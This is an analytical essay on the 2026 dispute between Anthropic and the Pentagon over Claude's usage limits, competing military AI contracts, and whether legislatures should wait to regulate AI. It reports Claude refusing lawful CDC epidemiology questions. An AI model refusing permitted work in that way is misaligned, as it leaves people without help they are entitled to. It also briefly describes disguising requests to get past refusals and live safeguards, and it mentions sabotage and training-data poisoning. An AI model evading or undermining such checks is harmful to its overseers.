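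*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the department asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this wording in a draft and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then hours later said to disregard that answer.

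Google signed in late April. The website The Information first reported the terms, which Reuters could not verify. According to the report, the parties agree that Google's system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used" for either, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement does not give Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

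Google's contract therefore mentions both uses that Anthropic refused and gives Google no obvious way to prevent either. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", which would normally create a duty. The quoted wording also leaves open who decides what oversight is "appropriate". Google has accepted that it cannot veto a lawful operation, even if it thinks the oversight is plainly inadequate. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

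That is a little too harsh. An official who ignored the wording would have trouble explaining to Congress why he had used the product against both parties' stated intention, though only if Congress found out.

xAI reached its agreement for classified systems in February, before either of them. Its terms were still not public in July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the department how they differed from later agreements.

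### Eight suppliers instead of one

In February, Claude had no rival on the military's classified networks. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for unclassified systems, but their models were not yet running on the classified ones. On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight companies to supply those networks. The eight included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI.

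The department said it wanted to avoid dependence on one vendor. Using several vendors is sensible and probably the best remedy for the reliance on Claude that had shocked Michael. It also weakens every supplier's bargaining position, because a department that can choose among eight suppliers has less need to accept any one company's conditions than a department with only one usable model. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

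Employees of OpenAI and Google had warned of this in an open letter quoted by Fortune (2026), writing of the Pentagon, "They're trying to divide each company." A developer might keep a limit if its rivals kept it too, but it cannot easily do so if it would lose the contract without preventing the use. OpenAI asked the department to offer every developer the same terms it had, which could have set a minimum. Google's reported terms two months later were looser. However, two contracts are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI's terms became somewhat stricter after the public criticism in March.

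Having more suppliers also makes AFPI's reliability argument less urgent. If the department can switch models, one company's known exclusions are inconvenient rather than dangerous. Hegseth's own memorandum calls for systems whose components the military can replace "at commercial velocity". With such systems, the department could use Claude for the many tasks Anthropic allows and another model for the rest. It could still refuse to buy from Anthropic under AFPI's accountability argument, but the need for a dependable supply would give it little reason to punish the company.

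### Secret terms and the power of Congress

Officials are accountable for a contract only if somebody can find out what they agreed to. The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get the military's AI contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon released more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Only one of the contracts covered the use of a developer's models on classified networks.

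Congress has learned little more about the eight agreements. Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth in March and again on July 6. In the second letter, she said the department had disclosed almost nothing about them except that they allowed "lawful operational use".

Contract terms can also change with the administration, and no legislature votes on them. A supporter of Hegseth could reply that elections are supposed to change policy. That is fair for general policy, since voters who elect a president to strengthen the military have in some sense chosen officials like Hegseth to do that. It is harder to say that they chose a particular clause on autonomous weapons they have never seen.

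The better reply is that Congress funds the department, oversees it and can legislate. At the April hearing, Hegseth asked for about $1.5 trillion, and Congress can attach conditions to that money. Senators also questioned officials about AI. At another hearing, Senator Mark Kelly pressed Michael on why the department had labeled Anthropic a risk while troops were using Claude, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon’s Decision*.

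Senator Jacky Rosen's exchange with Hegseth shows how much such questioning can achieve. She asked him to confirm that a human would always be in the loop when the military used AI for lethal targeting. He answered several times that the department follows the law. The Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, prompted him with "So the answer is yes". Hegseth repeated that the department follows the law, and eventually added, "AI is not making lethal decisions."

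Rosen had obtained a useful public statement about current practice, but it does not bind Hegseth or his successor. It also suggests that Anthropic's weapons limit restricted the department very little at the time. If humans were making every lethal decision anyway, the department mainly wanted the freedom to change that later without a supplier's permission. Hegseth's supporters would say that elected and appointed officials should have that freedom. Rosen wanted a firmer assurance and told Hegseth that the point was "more important than following the law".

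Congress's power to legislate is a good answer when lawmakers know what the department is doing and choose to leave it alone, but it is less convincing when they have not seen the contract terms. The department could answer much of this objection by showing the contracts to its oversight committees, in classified form where necessary, without giving any supplier a veto. Warren had asked for the full text of all eight agreements by July 20.

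## The view that developers should set limits until the law catches up

When Congress has made no rule and has not seen the contracts, the developer may be the only party outside the executive branch that can refuse a use of AI before it happens. Amodei thinks a developer should sometimes refuse. In CBS News' *Full interview*, recorded on the day of Trump's ban, he said that Anthropic accepted 98 or 99% of what the military wanted to do with Claude and would hold to its two exceptions until Congress acted.

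### Amodei's case

A developer knows things about its model that a buyer will struggle to learn. Amodei told CBS that current models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. *(Ir-)Responsible by Design*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, criticizes Anthropic but gives reasons to believe him on this point. Language models do poorly in situations that their training data did not cover, and such situations keep arising in battle. The paper also cites Anthropic's own finding that a small number of corrupted training samples can compromise a model of any size.

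But the department also knows a good deal about Claude. Judge Lin's August order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) describes how the department and outside cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate the real work and compare its answers with people's. Anthropic does not supervise these tests. The department also knows far better than Anthropic what a given operation demands. Anthropic's knowledge is therefore a good reason to listen to the company, and perhaps to treat a use as unsafe until tests show otherwise, but not to let the company make the final decision. Amodei said he had offered to help prototype autonomous weapons in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and that the department wanted this only if it could do whatever it liked from the start. If he is right, the department turned down the best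 way to find out whose judgment was better.

Amodei also worried about who would control autonomous weapons, and he asked the interviewer to imagine ten million drones under the control of one person or a few people. Human armies depend on many soldiers using their common sense, and some of them may refuse a terrible order. Better models would not remove this objection and might even strengthen it, because a government with reliable drones needs fewer soldiers. Amodei was arguing as a citizen on this point, since knowing how language models fail does not make anyone an expert on how a country should control its army.

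Amodei also made a simpler argument that doesn't depend on expertise. Anthropic is a private company and can choose whether to sell, and a department that dislikes its terms can go to another supplier. He said he would have respected that choice. Anthropic opened its appeal brief with the same concession, that the department "may choose its contractors" and negotiate its own terms. Courts have so far disagreed about whether the government could punish the company for refusing. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear one of the cases, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

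Anthropic wanted to sell Claude on condition that the buyer never use it in two ways. Such a condition is easier to dispute than a refusal to sell, because it continues to bind the buyer after delivery. But software companies often attach conditions to their licences, and this one was controversial mainly because the customer was an army.

Amodei's most original argument concerns uses that became harmful only when AI made them practical. Private firms collect data on Americans' locations, personal lives and political affiliations, and the government can buy it. Amodei said that analysing such data in bulk "actually isn't illegal" and that nobody had found it useful before AI. If an analyst needs an hour to piece together one person's life from purchased records, doing this for a million people would keep about 500 analysts busy for a year, and no agency would spend that much on people it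 did not suspect. A model that does the same work for a few cents a person removes the expense that protected them. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*, quotes his conclusion that the technology is advancing so fast "that it’s out of step with the law".

This is a good argument that no legislature has ever approved the practice, but a weaker one that Anthropic should be the one to stop it, since judges ordinarily decide what lawmakers meant. Congress was also partly aware of the problem. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. Amodei could reply, probably correctly, that few of those lawmakers were thinking about what a model could do with the data. He could add that Anthropic had no neutral option, because supplying the model without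 the restriction would also have settled the matter until Congress acted.

He does not want companies to have this role for long. He told CBS it was "not tenable in the long term" for a company and the Pentagon to argue over such questions, and that Congress needed to act. In an earlier interview, in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

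The CBS interviewer pointed out that Congress might never catch up with such fast-moving technology. Amodei answered that the issues are few, so "there's only catching up once". That was too optimistic, because within six weeks Anthropic was deciding which organizations could use Mythos Preview, and by the autumn it was deciding how much to disclose about weaknesses in encryption. A developer that sets a limit until the law catches up may end up setting a new one every few months.

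It is also unclear what would end the interim. If Congress passed a law letting the military run purchased data through a model, Amodei could no longer say that the law was out of date. Anthropic could still refuse to sell on those terms, and probably would, since it told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". It would then be relying only on its right to refuse.

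### How a developer limits a model

Anthropic limits what people do with commercial Claude through training, live safeguards and its usage policy. In the appeals court's September opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks at all, such as making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He wrote that Claude is also trained to follow a "constitution", a set of principles about matters such as privacy, political freedom and how to weigh being helpful against avoiding harm.

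The live safeguards monitor activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Suppose somebody asks the commercial version for help with a nerve agent. The model's training will probably make it refuse. If the person disguises the request well enough to avoid a refusal, a live safeguard may detect it and block the answer. If the safeguard also fails, the person has still broken the usage policy, and Anthropic can withdraw access.

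Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. Training still shaped the model's behavior, but Anthropic had tailored the model to national security work. The live safeguard gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. That left the usage policy, which Lin called "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically, read the department's prompts or directly see how the department used the model. It also could not add a new restriction to a model already in service, because changing Claude means training a replacement.

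The two limits at the center of the dispute therefore depended on the department keeping its word. An officer who wanted to run purchased location data through Claude would have faced a contract clause and perhaps a cautious lawyer, and Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told the company. The policy could not interrupt a military operation, which is a strong reply to Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations. For the same reason, it gave the public little protection if the department chose to ignore it. This also weakens Amodei's statement to CBS that, to Anthropic's knowledge, nobody in the field had run into either limit, because a company that cannot read the prompts would not normally know.

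A buyer cannot easily ignore training. An army that needs current models, for example, has to keep accepting new training from somebody. The government relied on this in its argument about future versions of Claude, and the appeals court accepted that argument. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's remark that the department cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber".

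Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas told the lawyers to forget about a kill switch and said the department was still worried because "The model is unpredictable". Amodei gives almost the same reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. Unpredictability is a reason to be careful with any model. It is a poor reason to prefer a supplier that says less about the problem, especially since the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

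### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that tracks and fights disease. This is the government's best example of a trained limit hindering its work. The model likely refused because an epidemiologist's questions about dangerous pathogens look much like those of someone planning an attack.

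Anthropic treated the episode as a customer using the wrong version of the product. It said once it knew of the problem, it worked promptly with its partners and the government so the agency could use Claude in a way suited to its mission. But the fix was not immediate, and an email from Anthropic's side of the negotiations with Michael, which began in December 2025, described the issue as "now almost resolved".

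The government's lawyers brought up the incident repeatedly and listed it among the reasons the department had lost trust in Anthropic. Lin was unimpressed, finding nothing to suggest that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic had fixed the problem. The appeals court gave such episodes more weight. In the September opinion, Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and cited this to support the department's finding of risk.

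The incident is very weak evidence that Anthropic might sabotage the military, because Claude refused openly, and a saboteur would try to keep the agency from noticing anything wrong. It better supports the complaint about reliability. A safeguard designed for the general public blocked lawful work at a health agency, apparently without anyone at Anthropic intending it, and even a short delay could matter in an outbreak. The incident also shows a gap in the argument that the developer knows best, because Anthropic understood its model but had not anticipated what the CDC would need from it.

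None of this has much bearing on the two limits Hegseth wanted to remove. They were terms in a contract, and a contract cannot make a model refuse a prompt. If the department feared refusals during an operation, it should have asked mostly about how the model was trained. An "all lawful uses" clause would not have prevented refusals, because a developer can agree to it and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful requests.

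### Nobody elected Anthropic

Michael told reporters during the dispute that the department would not let a company set policies beyond what Congress had passed. "That is not democratic," he said, according to Breaking Defense. Amodei agrees with much of this. When Anderson Cooper of CBS asked in the November 2025 interview who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one."

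He argues that declining to supply something is different from making a rule. Anthropic's policy bound only customers who had agreed to it, and Congress could have overruled the company at any time by passing a law. Michael described a process in which Congress writes bills, agencies write regulations and people comply. But Congress had written nothing about using AI to analyze purchased data in bulk, so Anthropic was not defying a decision by elected lawmakers. Michael could fairly answer that the president is elected too, and that a lawful choice by his officials counts for more than a CEO's opinion. That is a reason to let the government decide what it does itself, but it does not oblige a particular company to help.

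The objection is harder to answer when the limit is trained into the model. Lawfare reports that the government was concerned about undisclosed guardrails that would enforce the company's private view of morality. The department can read a contract and strike out a clause, but nobody can read a trained model in the same way. Michael had already publicly attacked Claude's constitution as an attempt to impose the company's values on Americans.

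Anthropic replies that it publishes the constitution, so the department can at least see what the company is aiming for. It also argued in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms instead of objecting in public. Also, no supplier offers a model without values. OPB points out that the developers of every leading model, including Musk's Grok, give it instructions that guide its values and behavior. A department that drops Claude will get another company's choices, possibly ones it likes better, but voters will not have approved those either.

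Dorsey and colleagues think neither side should set the standard. They write that a company's guardrails can add a layer of precaution but cannot replace a state's duty to review new weapons under international law. They also object that Anthropic's emphasis on reliability would allow autonomous weapons once the technology improves. They want binding international rules. That may be the right goal, but it would take longer than the legislation Amodei is waiting for, because many governments would have to agree instead of one legislature, and somebody would still have to decide what to supply in the meantime.

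### The government can buy elsewhere

Anthropic's limits may have constrained nobody, because OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the deadline. OpenAI had just said that it shared Anthropic's red lines, as Michigan Public reported in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

Replacing a model takes longer than signing a contract. When the Department of Health and Human Services told its employees to stop using Claude, it noted that ChatGPT and Gemini were still available. A Food and Drug Administration employee told NOTUS that for serious scientific work "there is no substitute", and that the decision would wipe out 18 months of effort. Amodei said on CBS that officers had told him losing Claude would set them back six to twelve months, perhaps more. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and one anonymous employee's account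 is limited evidence. Still, people who have built their work around one model will plausibly need months to move it to another. By May, the Defense Department had agreements with eight suppliers for its classified networks, so the delay was probably not much longer than that.

This weakens Amodei's case somewhat, because it depends on there being other suppliers that are not very good. When critics call a company's limit undemocratic, he answers that the government can go to another provider. If it can do so easily, the limit protects nobody from surveillance. If it cannot, Anthropic has real power over what the military does, and the complaint that nobody elected the company becomes much more serious.

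The best way to resolve this problem is to make a more modest claim for the limit. A refusal that delays the government by a few months gives Congress and the public time to notice the question, without deciding it for the country. Anthropic's refusal may have had more effect through the attention it attracted than through what it withheld. Hardly anyone outside the negotiations knew in 2025 that the department wanted these terms, but by March 2026 OpenAI was amending its own contract under public criticism.

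Refusing can also be reasonable when it does not change the outcome. A doctor who refuses to take part in an execution does not have to show that the prison will be unable to find another doctor. This is a sound defense of Anthropic's conduct, but it does not support the idea that developers' limits can stand in for law, because a refusal that does not change the outcome does not protect people from mass surveillance.

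Government pressure also affects how many substitute suppliers there are. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to the defense secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, the next supplier's willingness to accept any lawful use will be partly due to what happened to Anthropic, so it will be poor evidence that other developers see no problem with the uses.

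### Companies change their policies

Developers have often loosened their own rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. Meta did not allow military use of its Llama models until November 2024, when it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google and Meta justified their changes partly as a way to help democracies compete with authoritarian states, and they may well have meant it. The changes also let them sell or supply more to the American government, a very large customer.

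Anthropic has moved in the same direction by agreeing to drop most of its restrictions on military use. Shortly before Hegseth's deadline, it also amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. Dorsey and colleagues write that the amendment softened some of the original safeguards. The policy covers how Anthropic develops and releases models and does not directly affect what an army may do with them, but it was the company's best-known safety promise.

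People inside Anthropic acknowledge the pressure. Rogelberg quotes Amodei as saying that the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which its safety work makes harder to bear. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2026, wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In one apparent example, Amodei chose a much shorter waiting period for new models than he thinks is right.

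The obvious reply is that Anthropic kept the two limits when dropping them would have cost it much less. It told the court that the full set of penalties would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. A company suing over its losses has good reason to estimate them high, and Ma quotes Amodei saying soon after the ban that the impact of the designation was "fairly small", though he was referring to its legal reach, which was narrower than Hegseth had announced. Even on the lower estimate, Anthropic knowingly took a serious risk to keep limits on two uses that it put at 1 or 2% of the military's demand.

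However, a single refusal by one company is weak evidence for a general policy of relying on developers. Anthropic could afford to lose the business, and a reputation for trustworthiness helps it sell to other customers. A developer with weaker finances, or the same developer under different leadership, might decide differently. OpenAI, Meta and Google each changed a published rule without a vote or a hearing, which no law required.

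The department has the opposite fear. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios. Both fears arise because a developer can change its policy on its own unless a contract prevents it. A long contract with fixed terms would reassure the department that Anthropic could not add restrictions partway through. It would reassure everyone else less, because the two parties could agree to drop the existing limits at the next renewal and, under present practice, would not have to tell the public.

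## The view that legislatures should wait

Amodei defends developers' limits as a stopgap until Congress acts. Some legal scholars and economists think Congress should wait, because lawmakers who act before they understand a technology tend to write bad rules and then struggle to get rid of them. Few of them oppose all AI law, but they think courts, existing statutes and voluntary standards can handle most problems for now, and that a legislature will write a better law once it has seen what goes wrong.

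Amodei shares some of their worry. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes his warning that it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" while a technology is advancing rapidly. Frazier, who runs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, would reserve government intervention for proven risks from the most advanced models.

### The Collingridge dilemma

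In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why new technologies are hard to regulate. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) includes his own short version of the first half of this problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." A city planner in 1905 could have laid out streets to discourage cars but had no reason to. By 1960 the reasons were obvious, but rebuilding the city would have been expensive.

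People who favor waiting rely on the first half of the dilemma, but Collingridge didn't conclude that governments should wait. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted decisions that people could easily correct. He called the cost of fixing a mistaken decision its "control cost", and he preferred small, flexible projects to huge ones that a country could not afford to abandon. His advice applies to laws as well as machines, since mistaken laws can also be hard to fix. Whether to wait therefore depends on which would be harder to undo in a given case, a bad rule or a bad use of the technology.

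Late regulation has worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews four decades of pollution and safety regulation and finds that regulators usually started late and then caught up. Millions of polluting cars were on American roads before anyone made manufacturers clean them up. The article counts catching up late as success only where the environment was resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime. It also lists the kinds of technology that regulators have found hardest to manage, including "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a phrase that fairly describes a general-purpose AI model.

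### Early rules that stick

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that legislators are far more likely to err by rushing than by delaying, mainly because statutes are "sticky". Once a law is in force, companies reorganize to comply with it, and the people who earn a living from compliance have a reason to defend it. The law can then survive long after its rationale has gone.

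They give the example of thresholds based on training computation, which legislators chose to cover a handful of very large models. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will cross them too. California and New York have partly addressed this by limiting their main duties to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that small companies won't cross just because chips improve. Frazier notes, however, that startups dispute how much the exemption spares them.

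Dickinson and Frazier also cite California's flammability rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard. It spread flame-retardant chemicals through American homes, and the harm to health became clear only later. Their other example is the environmental impact statement, which federal agencies must prepare before major projects. An average statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and government auditors have found little information on whether the statements are worth preparing.

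These cases show that bad rules persist and spread. They are weaker evidence that early rules are worse than late ones, because neither rule was a hasty response to a new technology. Upholstered furniture was centuries old when California regulated it, and waiting another ten years would have helped only if someone had studied the chemicals in that time.

### What the option to wait is worth

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a regulator who has not yet acted holds what finance calls a "real option" and gives it up by passing a rule. A real option is the right to invest later without any obligation to do so. A company that can build a factory this year or next has one, and it is valuable because the company may learn something before it decides. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in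 Lawmaking*, had earlier compared a new law to an investment whose cost nobody can recover if the law turns out to be useless.

Suppose lawmakers fear a particular harm from AI but think there is an even chance that the danger is real. A rule passed today would prevent the harm but cost companies $100 million, which they could never recover. In a year, lawmakers will know whether the danger is real. If it is, they can pass a better rule that costs $80 million, and if it isn't, they can pass nothing. Waiting therefore lowers the expected cost of regulation to $40 million. It also carries a 5% chance that the harm happens during the year and does $500 million of damage, an expected loss of $25 million. The expected total is $65 million for waiting and $100 million for acting now, so the legislature should wait.

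Whether legislatures should wait depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. Waiting saves $60 million in regulatory costs, so if the harm would be $500 million, waiting is better as long as the chance of harm is below 12%. If the harm would be $5 billion, the chance has to be below 1.2%.

Pindyck (1998) formally modeled this trade-off for problems such as global warming in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. He found that the money companies can't recover after spending it on compliance is a reason to wait, while irreparable damage is a reason to act early, sometimes even when an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favors doing nothing. Rinehart's case rests mostly on the unrecoverable compliance costs.

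The example also assumes that lawmakers learn something from a year of waiting. Economists disagree about how such learning happens, which matters for policy. In Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), people discover harms only by using the technology. Say a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 3 in each if it is harmful, and there is a 45% chance that it is. Society loses 0.35 on average by adopting it fully in the first period. But full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, so society can drop it if it is, and otherwise gain 1 in the second period. That gives an average second-period gain of 0.55, which exceeds the first-period loss. If society cannot drop the technology, it expects to lose 0.35 in each period, and the case for rapid adoption disappears.

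Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, start from a similar uncertainty and recommend adopting the technology gradually. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, even if no one uses the technology. They also find that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. On these assumptions, the value of learning is a reason to delay adoption rather than legislation.

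People learn about AI both from testing before release and from use. Anthropic learned from its own tests how good Mythos Preview was at hacking, before it gave outsiders access. But Claude's refusals to answer epidemiologists' questions were discovered only through actual work at the CDC. Gans's argument fits ordinary uses like the CDC's, where someone notices the problem and can fix it within weeks. It is much less reassuring about a capability that could do great damage the first time somebody misuses it.

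Some who recommend patience still want Congress to act. A Washington Legal Foundation article (2025) says that the best response to uncertainty about AI "is often to wait for additional information", but it also calls for federal law to override the states, whose legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. Companies would find one rulebook easier to follow than fifty. But a federal statute that blocks state laws is as hard to change as any other, and it would stop lawmakers from learning by comparing what different states try.

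### What would govern in the meantime

The first substitute for a new statute is the general law that courts already apply. Dickinson and Frazier point out that defamation has never depended on whether a person wrote the words, so a court can hold a company liable if it keeps publishing a model's damaging falsehoods. If an autonomous machine injures somebody, a court can ask whether the design was defective, the warnings were adequate and the operator was careless. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that no legislator could have predicted. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to work in many fields: AI, unlike early space travel, mostly speeds up activities that existing jurisdictions cover.

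However, the method needs a plaintiff. A patient who receives a wrong diagnosis usually knows that something went wrong and whom to sue, but a person will probably never find out that an agency has run their purchased location data through a model.

The second substitute is soft law. *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) defines it as instruments that set substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce, such as professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and voluntary programs. Marchant, who helped popularize the idea of the pacing problem, has little faith in statutes on AI. He told ASU News, in *Exploring the intersection of law and technology*, that any law from Congress would be obsolete "by the time the ink dries", and that the courts would need several years to settle the main questions.

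A standards body can write and revise soft law without the formal steps of rulemaking, and companies in many countries can adopt it. Marchant still calls it a second-best solution and describes its unenforceability as its "Achilles' heel", since only careful developers comply. He suggests that others could enforce it indirectly. If an insurer refuses to cover a hospital unless its diagnostic software meets a published standard, the hospital has to comply even though no law requires it. Regulators can also pursue a company for deceiving its customers if it advertises a code of conduct and then ignores it. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, also call private standards a "second-best" approach, but they consider it the most promising one in practice, provided that many interested groups take part in writing the standards.

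Soft law for AI has an uneven record so far. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Gutierrez and Marchant, counted 634 soft-law programs for AI from 2001 to 2019 and found that only about 30% publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on the promises they had made to the Biden administration from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The government had created no way to monitor the promises, and some were so vague that it was unclear what would count as keeping them. The scores rely on public information, so a company may have done more than it disclosed, which the public cannot check.

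Soft law is weakest when the user is the government. No insurer can make the Department of Defense follow a professional code, and in his January memorandum Hegseth tried to remove the suppliers' own codes from the department's contracts.

### Laws that expire

A legislature can also act now and limit how long its mistakes last. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the law's supporters have to make their case again. Dickinson and Frazier, who would prefer no new statute, recommend sunset clauses if legislators insist on passing one. They would also require a review of whether the law worked and add a "sunrise" clause, which keeps a law from taking effect until a condition is met, such as the agency in charge having people who can evaluate a model.

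A sunset clause can change the result of the earlier example. Suppose the $100 million rule lapses after a year unless lawmakers renew it, and companies spend only $20 million before then. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the mistake costs $20 million instead of $100 million. The expected cost of acting now falls to $60 million, slightly less than the $65 million for waiting.

Utah has tried putting an expiry date on an AI law. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on May 1, 2024, and required people in licensed occupations, such as psychologists and accountants, to tell clients when they were dealing with generative AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the act was due to expire on May 7, 2025. In March of that year, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the date to July 1, 2027, and a companion bill narrowed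 the act. The deadline made lawmakers look at the law again, but less than eleven months was a short time to test it.

The act also lets Utah try out rules on individual companies. It set up an AI office that runs a "learning laboratory" and can grant developers temporary relief from regulation, according to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025). A company can test a product that might otherwise break a rule, and the state can see what happens before it writes a permanent rule.

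An expiry date is less dependable when the government relies on what the law allows. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. In June 2026, Section 702 was about to expire because Congress had not renewed it, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026). But a court approves the collection each year, and *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the law lets the collection continue until the current approval runs out. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702.

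Section 702 grants a power, whereas most proposed AI laws restrict one. This matters for sunset clauses because a divided legislature often does nothing. If a ban on fully autonomous weapons has a sunset clause, inaction ends the ban and the department can decide for itself again. Congress could instead ban the weapons indefinitely and permit particular types for two years at a time. Officials who wanted to keep a permitted weapon would then have to persuade Congress that it had worked.

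### When waiting costs the most

The case for waiting is weakest when the harm would be permanent. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harms of delay can multiply, while the burdens of early action only add up. An extra safeguard on a model that helps run a power grid costs roughly what it takes to build and operate the safeguard. If the model fails without it, the failure can spread to hospitals and water systems that depend on the grid. The argument has little force for AI systems that aren't connected to others in this way.

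Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest case of his dilemma, but according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, its safety record has been remarkably good because engineers built several layers of protection into a small number of plants, and competent organizations ran them. Operators could not have waited to learn from a series of meltdowns which layers they needed. The most advanced AI models also come from a few companies with large facilities, so similar precautions are possible while developers keep control of their models, but not after they publish the weights.

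In Rinehart's terms, delay can also make the option it is supposed to preserve harder to exercise. Federal agencies soon came to rely on Claude, for example. If the military comes to depend on a model for analysing purchased data about Americans, Congress will still be free to forbid the practice in two years, but it will then be taking away something that commanders say they need.

Finally, while a legislature waits, a company or agency sets the limit by default. Supporters of waiting could reply that this is an advantage, because a company can correct a bad usage policy in an afternoon, whereas Congress may take a decade to repeal a bad statute. But correcting a policy often doesn't undo what people did under it, and an agency can keep a bad policy for years if nobody outside knows about it.

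Rinehart argues, in response to people who say the risks are too great to wait, that existing tools are already robust. He cites more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection and product recall powers. He adds that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". Dickinson and Frazier concede that truly new, systemic risks may need a statute, as long as it is narrow and temporary. This brings them fairly close to people who want early legislation on a few dangerous capabilities, though the two groups still disagree about how much evidence of danger lawmakers should require before acting.

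If detection is the priority, someone in government has to be able to see how AI is being used. Company redactions and secret military contracts now hide much of this, so Congress could wait a year and learn little. A law requiring confidential disclosure to Congress would cost little and be easy to repeal, so even people who firmly favor waiting have reason to support it.

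## How fast legislatures have moved compared with AI

Supporters of waiting to legislate assume that a legislature can act once it has seen what goes wrong. That depends on how long a law takes to make and how much AI changes in the meantime. A few laws on frontier AI developers are now far enough along to compare the two.

### From bill to enforceable law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all put duties on frontier developers, but they took very different amounts of time.

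| | **SB 53 (California)** | **RAISE Act (New York)** | **AI Act (EU)** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Introduced** | January 7, 2025 | March 5, 2025 | April 21, 2021 |
| **Final legislative vote** | September 13, 2025 | June 12, 2025 | May 21, 2024 |
| **Signed** | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | June 13, 2024 |
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 1, 2024 |
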